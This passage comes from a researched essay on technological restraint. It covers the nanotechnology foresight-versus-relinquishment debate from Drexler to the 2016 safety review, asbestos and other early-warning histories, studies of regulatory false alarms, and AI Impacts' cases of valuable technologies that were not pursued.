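Armstrong and colleagues did not relax that assumption, but one can. In the first row of the table, where nothing is known about capabilities, if both teams think cutting corners is only four-fifths as dangerous as it really is, the same balancing calculation gives a safety level of 0.75 instead of 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 25 percent. If they think it is half as dangerous, they take no precautions at all and disaster is certain. An accurate and believable hazard map would bring the chance back to 0. So in this model, information about hazards can reduce the danger, even though information about who is ahead can increase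 it.

Many documents contain information about both hazards and capabilities. For example, a laboratory that shows how a virus could become more contagious also shows that someone can make it so. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even demonstrating that something is possible may attract more competition. A sensible publisher would therefore describe the hazard, the pathway to harm and the safeguards in full, but be more careful about disclosing how close each developer is to a given capability.

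However, secrecy can obstruct the trust that rivals need for an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues concede. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. Regulators also need to know what developers can do. Developers could avoid some of the problem by reporting their capabilities to a regulator in confidence, if the regulator can keep the information secret.

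### How momentum breaks

Hughes himself did not believe that technologies were unstoppable. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, he said that technology has "a tremendous momentum", but he preferred to think of it as something people do. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) attributes to him the view that technology does not drive itself and that social pressures and constraints help determine its direction.

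His favourite example was electricity in Britain. Large power systems had to cross the boundaries of many small local authorities, and the British valued their local governments enough to reject such systems for many years. That choice had lasting effects, but it only delayed the larger systems, and Britain began building a national grid in the late 1920s. The case is good evidence that people can control the timing and form of a technology, but weaker evidence that they can refuse it for good.

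Mature systems can also change direction if enough of their parts come under pressure at once. In his 1994 essay, Hughes pointed to the American car industry, which had for decades built large cars that used a lot of fuel. In the 1970s, higher oil prices, pollution laws and foreign competition all arrived within a few years, and manufacturers began to build smaller, cleaner cars. If this is typical, people who want to change an established technology should work on its prices, laws and customers together, and expect to redirect it more often than to end it. Judging how often people have restrained a technology altogether requires a collection of cases.

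Believing that a technology is inevitable can make it harder to stop. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that technology may not drive history, but that the belief that it does has real consequences when influential people hold it. A developer who is sure that a rival will build something regardless has a reason to build it first. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

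Correcting such a belief ought to be easier than scrapping a factory, but it has to happen early. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles to their own 40, but by 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

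## Nanotechnology: foresight in place of relinquishment, 1986 to 2016

People can study a technology's dangers while there is time, instead of racing a rival to build it. In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued for studying the dangers of machines that nobody could yet build. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) predicted assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by placing atoms a few at a time. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to string amino acids into proteins. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins, use them to build better tools, and eventually make assemblers that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

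Self-replication was the main danger. If each replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one becomes nearly 69 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours, provided they don't run out of materials. Drexler feared that tough replicators able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. He also thought that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its workers, and that a totalitarian one might get rid of them.

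### Drexler's argument for foresight

Drexler spread his reasoning over several chapters, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every step towards assemblers brings medical, economic or military benefits, so competing companies and states will keep taking those steps.
2. Nobody can reliably stop them. If some researchers abstain, others will do the work. A ban in one country hands the lead to another, inspectors could not verify a worldwide ban, and imposing one by force would mean conquering nuclear powers.
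3. A single accident with the wrong replicator could be irreversible, so people cannot afford to learn from their mistakes.
4. The laws of physics that govern ordinary matter are well understood, so engineers can work out much of what assemblers could do before anyone builds one.
5. People who know what is coming can prepare defences that work.

Drexler wrote that people could do little to slow technology, but "we can speed the growth of foresight". He therefore argued that effort should go into foresight and defence rather than stopping the research. He still wanted activists to press for delaying particular threats until defences were ready, and he wanted the democracies to keep a large enough lead to proceed carefully.

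He thought dangerous replicators would be much easier to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so he expected a period of danger. He proposed that the first developers give replicators a counter that limited the number of copies, or make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Everyone else would experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. The work space, no wider than a human hair, would be surrounded by layers of sensors and diamond, and a small incendiary charge would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. Engineers could safely test defences against replicators in these laboratories until they had an "active shield", a population of nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs.

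### Testing the premises

The futurist Richard Slaughter admired much of the book, but in his review, Foresight International's *Engines of Creation*, he complained that Drexler had assumed the technology was inevitable without showing that it was. Anyone who accepts this assumption will discuss how to guide assemblers without asking whether people need them. Slaughter also thought the book imagined rapid technological change but no political change. He had a point, since Drexler planned around a contest with the Soviet Union, which dissolved five years after the book came out.

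Competition produced a nanotechnology industry. Worldwide spending on research and development had reached about $4 billion by 2001, according to *The Big Down* (2003), a critical survey by ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group. But companies and governments competed for whatever would pay soonest, which was mostly new materials, coatings and electronics, and assemblers were decades away. Researchers also took some of the early steps on Drexler's route. In 2003, for instance, biochemists in Seattle announced they had designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Such work turned out to be worth doing for medicine and basic science, so it gave nobody a particular reason to go on to assemblers. Competition can make general progress very hard to stop without making any one machine inevitable, at least on a timescale that matters to planners. This is consistent with Bostrom's completion conjecture,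 which concerns the very long run.

Drexler's argument against bans was stronger. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, which inspectors can look for, but a dangerous replicator would be microscopic. Biochemistry also leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no obvious point for a ban to begin. But these are problems with permanently banning a mature technology. The short 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA held without inspectors, partly because few people could do the experiments. Even fewer could work on assemblers in 1986. Drexler hardly considered such a temporary halt, although his selective delay comes close to it.

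His alternative was not obviously easier than a ban. It required a group of democracies to get well ahead of their rivals, keep their methods secret, perhaps destroy the records of how they made the first assemblers, and stop the rivals from catching up. He admitted that secrecy would only delay them.

The premise about physical law is the most original part of the argument. Drexler distinguished between predicting science and predicting engineering. Nobody can know in advance what scientists will discover, but an engineer only has to show that a design will work well enough. A bridge stands as long as its cables are stronger than the load, whatever the exact figures. Before Voyager reached Saturn, scientists could calculate how good its pictures of the rings would be, though not what they would show. Leonardo da Vinci designed sound gears and ball bearings because he understood geometry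 and leverage, but his aircraft could not have flown as described because nobody understood aerodynamics. Drexler thought chemists knew more about molecular bonds than Leonardo knew about steel, and that living cells proved molecular machines could work.

This is good evidence that some kind of molecular machinery is possible, but weaker evidence that it could make almost anything. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms at will. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such systems would eventually be. Even a correct proof that a machine would work does not show when anyone will build it, which people need to know to decide whether to prepare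 for it now.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Drexler and his best-known critic, Bill Joy, disagreed about whether defences would work. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had first read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it soothing. When he reread it in 1999, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of the section on dangers, and he thought some of the safeguards naive.

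Joy (2000), in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single replicator can become many. He also argued that these technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, so knowledge alone would enable a small group to cause mass destruction. He thought active shields would not help, because they could not be ready in time and a shield powerful enough to protect the biosphere might malfunction and attack it, as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

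Joy knew this would be difficult. Inspectors would have to check companies' laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would threaten privacy and trade secrets. He proposed new protections for intellectual property, an oath for scientists like the one doctors take, and a duty to blow the whistle. As evidence that relinquishment was possible, he pointed to the United States, which had given up biological weapons unilaterally. Its leaders had realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

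That precedent supports Joy only in part. Biological weapons had no commercial market, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. More importantly, the United States gave up one use of biology but continued the science. Joy was considering a much broader relinquishment, and he never specified which kinds of knowledge people should stop pursuing.

He was also wrong about the timing. A physicist had told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules were now practical, which persuaded him that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen in that time.

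### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy by giving him an early copy of a book about intelligent machines. He accepted Joy's account of the dangers and often defended it against people who thought it far-fetched. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large an area of technology people should give up.

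He thought that giving up nanotechnology as a whole was impossible, because it came from a general trend towards smaller things that ran through a great many separate projects. He also thought it would be wrong, since it would mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments. A broad ban, he argued, would push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He proposed giving up only narrow categories of design, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment and machines that carry their own instructions for doing so. In the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a replicator could not copy itself without receiving instructions from a secure central computer.

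The claim that a ban would drive work underground depends on how difficult the work is. If building assemblers would take thousands of specialists decades, nobody could do it in secret, and a ban would slow it greatly. If a small group could build one in a basement, a ban would fail, but so would a rule against particular designs, because terrorists would ignore that too. Kurzweil argues more convincingly that a narrow ban leaves a large legitimate community that can notice threats and work on defences. In a later article, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he warned that broad relinquishment would distract people from that work.

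Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence could keep up, estimating that the damage they did was worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is weak because computer users learn to stop viruses by suffering many small attacks, whereas the first grey goo attack might leave no chance to learn. Kurzweil replied that people would take a lethal threat far more seriously, which is probably true, but that would not give them practice in stopping one.

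### The Foresight guidelines

The narrow rules Kurzweil had in mind already existed in draft. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology, and in February 1999 twelve people met in Monterey, California, to write guidelines for developers. The institute published a version in June 2000, after a session that Joy attended. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful.

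The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". To prevent this, other rules stated that developers should make devices depend on a fuel or vitamin that does not occur in nature, give them an expiry date, or control them by broadcast. Developers should also encrypt each device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it completely and the replicator would fail. This was meant to stop replicators from evolving as living things do, where a small copying error usually leaves a working organism that is slightly different.

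These measures are fairly convincing against accidents. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Merkle quoted an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American research group, which held that grey goo would need five capabilities in a single tiny device. It would have to move about, protect itself from its surroundings, carry and interpret its own blueprint, digest whatever it found, and build copies of itself from the resulting material. In fault-tree terms this is an AND gate, because all five must be present. A factory machine needs only the last, so nobody would make grey goo just by forgetting to switch something off.

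The guidelines did much less about people who wanted to build it. The group opposed using a ban to keep nanotechnology from them, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. That argument overlooks how much slower the 0.01 percent might be. Compliance with the guidelines was also voluntary, though the drafters hoped that a later version could become law. They were encouraged that private companies had voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines, but those companies were already doing the experiments that the rules covered.

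By 2004 Drexler had moved on from the free-roaming replicator. He and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need one, because small fixed machines could pass parts along to larger ones, as in an ordinary factory. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that a machine taken out of such a system would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. The main worry then became what the factories would make, including large quantities of cheap weapons. Jacobstein's draft also had a section on the toxicity of tiny particles, a hazard absent from the rules of 2000. He thought it reasonable to assume that regulators would deal with this hazard by extending ordinary workplace and environmental rules.

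### The particles on sale

While the Foresight group debated replicators, companies were selling simpler nanotechnology, such as titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen, and starting to produce carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin, strong fibres. These materials couldn't copy themselves, but their small size made them a possible hazard. Grinding a gram of powder from particles a micrometre across down to 20 nanometres, a fiftieth of the diameter, produces 125,000 times as many particles with 50 times the total surface area. Reactions with living tissue happen at the surface, and smaller particles can also reach places that larger ones can't.

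The ETC Group called for a moratorium on commercial nanomaterials in 2002, before that year's World Summit on Sustainable Development. *The Big Down*, which the group published in January 2003, repeated the call and added that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, even in the laboratory, without broad public assessment. Pat Mooney, the group's director, told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the moratorium on materials could be short if scientists agreed on safety procedures and government oversight. His highest priority was an international body to evaluate new technologies.

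Supporters of nanotechnology mostly answered the more exotic demand, a halt to molecular manufacturing. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had helped to write the Foresight guidelines, said this was like "calling for a moratorium on faster-than-light travel", since nobody was doing it. But the group's point about particles was a good one. Regulators did not test a nano-sized ingredient if they had already approved the same chemical in larger form, as ETC Group (2003) complained that April, and people were already rubbing such ingredients on infants. Kevin Ausman of Rice University, who had accused the group of quoting his colleagues selectively, told the Taipei Times (2003) that it was the first non-scientific organisation to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials, but he was dismayed that it mixed this with science fiction.

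No government imposed the moratorium. In Britain, where newspapers had covered grey goo enthusiastically, ministers asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation and concentrated on nanoparticles. Ann Dowling, who chaired the inquiry, said there was "a gap in the current regulation of nanoparticles" (Kalaugher, *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology*, 2004). The inquiry recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals, which would trigger safety tests.

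The inquiry proposed prohibiting only the deliberate release of loose nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean up polluted land, until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Everything else could continue with precautions. Journalists disagreed about whether this amounted to a halt. BBC News' *'Tighter controls' for tiny science* (2004) reported that the inquiry saw no need to ban production of nanoparticles, while The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reported that it wanted to prohibit production of "free" ones. The proposal was much like the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil had described, though he had been discussing a different hazard.

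The government was slower to pay for the research. In 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, which advised ministers, found that Britain had spent an average of only about £600,000 a year studying the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

### The 2006 safety agenda and its review

In November 2006 Andrew Maynard and thirteen other specialists published an agenda in *Nature* under the title *Safe handling of nanotechnology*. They set five challenges, each with a deadline:

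| Challenge | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Set up research programmes focused on risk | 12 months |
| Build systems to assess a nanomaterial's effects over its whole life | 5 years |
| Build models that predict effects on health and the environment | 10 years |
| Develop instruments to measure exposure in air and water | 3 to 10 years |
| Develop and validate toxicity tests | 5 to 15 years |

This was only a plan for making a hazard map. Manufacturers could make thousands of different particles, varying in size, shape and coating, and toxicologists had no agreed ways to test them or to measure how much workers inhaled.

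Researchers and regulators did map some of the hazards. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh and elsewhere reported that long, straight carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. Because injection is a poor imitation of breathing, the experiment established a hazard but left the risk to workers uncertain. It also suggested which tubes to avoid. In 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limiting workers' exposure to the finest titanium dioxide dust to 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, an eighth of its recommended limit for the coarser dust. From 2013 European law required cosmetics companies to identify nano-sized ingredients on the label.

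Maynard and Robert Aitken, another of the original fourteen, reviewed the agenda in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2016. They found that researchers had made considerable progress but important work remained. By then every deadline had passed except the outer limit for toxicity tests. People had been using some of the products for well over a decade, so some of the hazard research came after the exposure it was supposed to guide. No disaster followed, but that is more reassuring about sudden harm than about diseases like those from asbestos, which can take 20 to 50 years to appear.

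### The map and the outcome

By 2016, thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody had built a self-replicating assembler, and the hazard regulators faced was dust. The Foresight guidelines prohibited free-living replicators, but the absence of replicators is little evidence that the guidelines worked, because nobody was able to build one. No known laboratory could have built such a machine and chose not to, which would have been better evidence.

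Some restraint may have been less deliberate. Drexler argued in 2004 that the leaders of the American nanotechnology programme had excluded molecular manufacturing partly because they feared that grey goo would turn the public against them. If he was right, a vivid description of the hazard reduced funding for the technology, which is the opposite of the usual worry that studying a danger will speed it up. But many chemists thought assemblers would not work, and that would have been enough to prevent funding.

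The simplest explanation is that the feared technology has not arrived. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, found that academics paid little explicit attention to manufacturing with atomic precision, although the fields that might lead to it, such as building structures out of DNA, were active. Drexler described what replicators could do if somebody built them, and he may still be right, but his map was a poor guide to what would need attention first.

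Drexler's distinction between science and engineering helps explain why. He could calculate what a machine made of known atoms would do, but scientists have to discover how a lung reacts to a new particle. His method was therefore most useful for describing machines decades away and of little use for the powders that companies were about to sell. Others could still have anticipated the problem. Doctors had known for decades that asbestos was dangerous, and in 1995 the physician Anthony Seaton and his colleagues proposed that ultrafine particles in polluted air might explain some deaths from heart disease. People looking for hazards would probably have identified nanoparticles sooner if they had started with what damages lungs instead of with assemblers.

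It is harder to tell whether the attention to grey goo did any harm. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* describes how Joy's article, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and the ETC Group's campaign all made trouble for nanotechnology within a few years. The controversy must have taken up time that toxicologists could have used. But it also helped to prompt the British inquiry, which dismissed the grey goo scenario and found the gap in the rules on particles. An organisation that wanted a halt did the most to publicise that gap.

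## What collected cases show about warnings and restraint, 2001 to 2023

Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology are only two cases, and someone could have picked two others to draw different lessons. Between 2001 and 2023, several researchers compiled larger sets of cases. Some looked for early warnings and traced how people responded. Others looked for technological restraint, in which people who could have pursued a valuable technology delayed, limited or abandoned it. The results depend heavily on how each researcher chose the cases.

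### Warnings that came early

The first large collection of warnings was the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked specialists to write the histories of 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos, benzene and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. Each author had to date the first warning, describe what people did with it, and give the costs and benefits. The oldest warning, about injuries from radiation, came in 1896. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, the agency's director, wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to explain delays in acting even better than a lack of trustworthy information.

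A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It also covered technologies whose harms were still disputed, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops.

Neither volume can show how reliable early warnings are, because the editors mostly started from hazards that had proved real and looked back for the first person to notice. Suppose 20 technologies turn out to be harmful and 200 harmless, and people gave early warnings about all of the harmful ones and 60 of the harmless ones. A study of the harmful technologies would find an ignored warning every time, but only 20 of the 80 warnings, or one in four, would have been correct.

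### Asbestos, from first warning to ban

Histories of ignored warnings can still show what went wrong between the warning and the response. Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace what followed, mainly in Britain. These are the main dates, with the later bans added:

| Year | Evidence | Response |
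|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that the dust injures workers' lungs | None |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work | A British inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of industrial diseases |
| 1918 | Insurers in the United States and Canada notice the disease | They stop covering asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A quarter of 363 British workers examined have asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs | The world's first asbestos dust rules, in 1931 |
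| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected rate of lung cancer in workers exposed for 20 years | No new rules until 1969 |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer | The British limit of 1969 takes no account of cancer |
| 1986 | The World Health Organization's cancer agency finds no known safe level for any type | France bans asbestos in 1997; Britain bans white asbestos, the last type in use, in 1999 |

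Deane's warning about asbestos came 33 years before the first rules and about a century before the British ban. An EU-wide ban took full effect in 2005. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1999 forecast of 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the European Union over the following 35 years, and suggest that all asbestos diseases together might kill up to 400,000 people.

Some of the early failures would have taken very little effort to avoid. A London doctor, Montague Murray, told the 1906 inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray added that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust. Nobody checked the patient's story or examined the people still working there, although Deane had already suggested what death statistics to collect.

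Asbestos diseases develop slowly, which later protected the industry. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. By then the factory was usually cleaner, so its owners could argue that the harmful conditions were gone, and it would take another few decades to find out whether the new ones were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and others who used asbestos were often in greater danger. Inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

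A former director of Johns Manville, once the world's largest asbestos company, argued that research, insistent warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the product too. He may have been right about the lives, but saving the product is less plausible because a few months' exposure can be enough to cause mesothelioma. What Deane knew in 1898 justified ventilation and a count of the dead, though not yet a ban. The count would have strengthened the case for stopping asbestos use much sooner.

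### The search for false alarms

One objection to a collection of ignored warnings is that regulators also overreact. While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched more systematically for false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner presented the results in the agency's second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

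They counted a case as a false alarm if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence established with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They defined high confidence as at least 67 percent. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and assembled 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. For each case they consulted international scientific panels if there were any, then national agencies, then journal articles.

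They accepted only four of the 88. Their full list breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
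| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false alarms was about swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one soldier died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease began to spread, but officials thought they could not distribute it in time. About 40 million people received the vaccine before doctors linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and the government suspended the programme. By mid-December the government knew of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost over $100 million. Lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

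In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than expected. From 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. American regulators were also slow to let companies irradiate food to kill bacteria, although repeated reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

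Regulators restricted a technology in only two of the four cases, saccharin and food irradiation, and saccharin stayed on sale. In the other two, the government took additional action, and the vaccine programme caused harm. The study is therefore weak evidence about what society loses when a technology is halted by mistake. The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium would not have qualified for the study because scientists, rather than regulators, imposed it.

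### Did the authors favour precaution?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could make even nonexistent risks look real. For example, regulators often assume the worst about a chemical to be cautious. Cox accused the study of treating such assumptions as facts, and some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation.

The standards were uneven. The researchers called something a false alarm only if they were highly confident that it did no harm, but they called it a real risk if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, however small the resulting danger. They listed monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe. Under this rule, heavy regulation of a tiny risk would never count as a mistake.

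There is also reason to suspect a leaning towards precaution. Hansen was on the editorial team of the 2013 volume, and Tickner had reviewed material for the first. David Gee, who started the project, wrote the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, which attributes resistance to the precautionary principle largely to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much evidence. But the 88 cases came mostly from people who argued against precaution, and the researchers published their verdict on each case so that others could check it.

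Their figure of four false alarms is best read as a minimum. Of the 32 cases where they reached a clear verdict on the original risk, 4 were false alarms, or about 13 percent. If all the undecided cases eventually proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56 percent. Neither percentage is the error rate of regulation in general, because the researchers studied complaints about regulation. The critics who made those complaints had included some very poor examples, such as global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

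Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They also argue that regulators generally discover needless restrictions quickly. That can happen with a product already on sale, because its makers have good reason to complain. But if a restriction stops a technology before anyone has developed it, there may be no makers to complain, and nobody may notice the loss. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings*, a comment on the second volume, makes the related point that any choice that helps or harms some people also prevents other benefits and harms, which might have gone to different people.

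### Three technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, has looked for forgone benefits of this kind. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others, or for ethical reasons. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these estimates of the value forgone:

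| Technology | Value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grows into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Human challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in all | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get no credit for benefits |

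Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, mainly by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. It might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Restrictions on nuclear power cause deaths mainly through air pollution from the fossil fuels that replace it. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease by chance. Nobody ran a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

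The estimates are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarizes the three cases, puts the annual cost of restricting nuclear power as high as tens of billions of dollars in some countries, above the range in the table. For challenge trials, it gives only "many thousands of lives". The larger figure for challenge trials is probably too high, because vaccine was scarce for months after the first approvals, and earlier approval would have saved people only if factories could have supplied the doses.

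Norms, as well as fines and laws, help explain the restraint. A drug company that infected volunteers against its regulator's orders would lose its standing in medicine and might not survive. AI Impacts thinks such norms are strongest when they support rules a regulator can enforce. Norms also vary by country. France, for example, built reactors, while Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

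Scientists have the most influence over a field's norms when the field is young and small. Few climate researchers would discuss geoengineering until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Regulators become more important later, and their incentives are lopsided. People blame an ethics board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but nobody holds it responsible for the deaths that result when it refuses a trial and a vaccine arrives late.

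Restraint can also keep a technology expensive. Costs usually fall by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If the fraction is 20 percent, ten doublings reduce the cost to

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of the original. If people stop building after three doublings, the cost stays at 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and a rival that began at the same price and kept going ends up nearly five times cheaper. So a halt can gather momentum too, because the abandoned technology looks worse every year. AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power after about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction, and that safety rules have raised building costs in the United States tenfold.

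Hansen and Tickner explain the same events differently, mainly blaming inflation, expensive borrowing and slower growth in demand for electricity. Utilities were cutting back years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By September 1974 they had delayed 57 of 191 American nuclear projects, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. The two explanations partly overlap, since safety rules were one reason that reactors needed so much capital. But if the economics would have stopped most of the plants anyway, America resisted much less temptation than AI Impacts supposes.

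### The geoengineering trap

Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. AI Impacts points out that evidence on safety is missing because people have opposed even small-scale research. Opponents then cite the lack of evidence as a reason to oppose the next experiment.

In 2021, researchers on Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) planned to test their equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, asked them to cancel the test. In their letter, the groups warned of catastrophic consequences and of moral hazard, meaning that the prospect of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took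 place.

The informal halt on stratospheric experiments stopped people from mapping the hazards, whereas the recombinant DNA moratorium came with a request for research on the hazards of that work. The stratospheric halt also has no end date, and no institution has the authority to lift it.

More research would not remove the difficulty entirely. Releasing a kilogram of particles could show how they react with ozone, but not how years of spraying would affect the monsoon. Opponents may also reasonably fear that each successful experiment would make deployment more likely. If moral hazard is their main concern, no evidence about safety will satisfy them. They should say so, because asking for proof of safety implies that proof would change their minds.

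### Who could have captured the value?

AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. Society might gain trillions from a technology without any one company or government gaining enough to be tempted to develop it. A vaccine maker that finished a month sooner would have saved many lives but might not have sold many more doses.

This doubt applies more to some of the three cases than to others. On the least favourable figures, geoengineering would bring a benefit of $1 trillion a year and cost $10 billion. Any country that received more than 1 percent of the benefit would gain even if it paid the whole cost, and several large countries might receive that much. But the benefit would arrive around the middle of the century, so governments have not yet been strongly tempted. Utilities could have captured part of the value of nuclear power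 as cheaper electricity, though not the value of cleaner air. The challenge trials are probably the weakest example of a company giving up a fortune, but they are a strong example of ethics rules being upheld when many lives were at stake.

### A longer list of abandoned technologies

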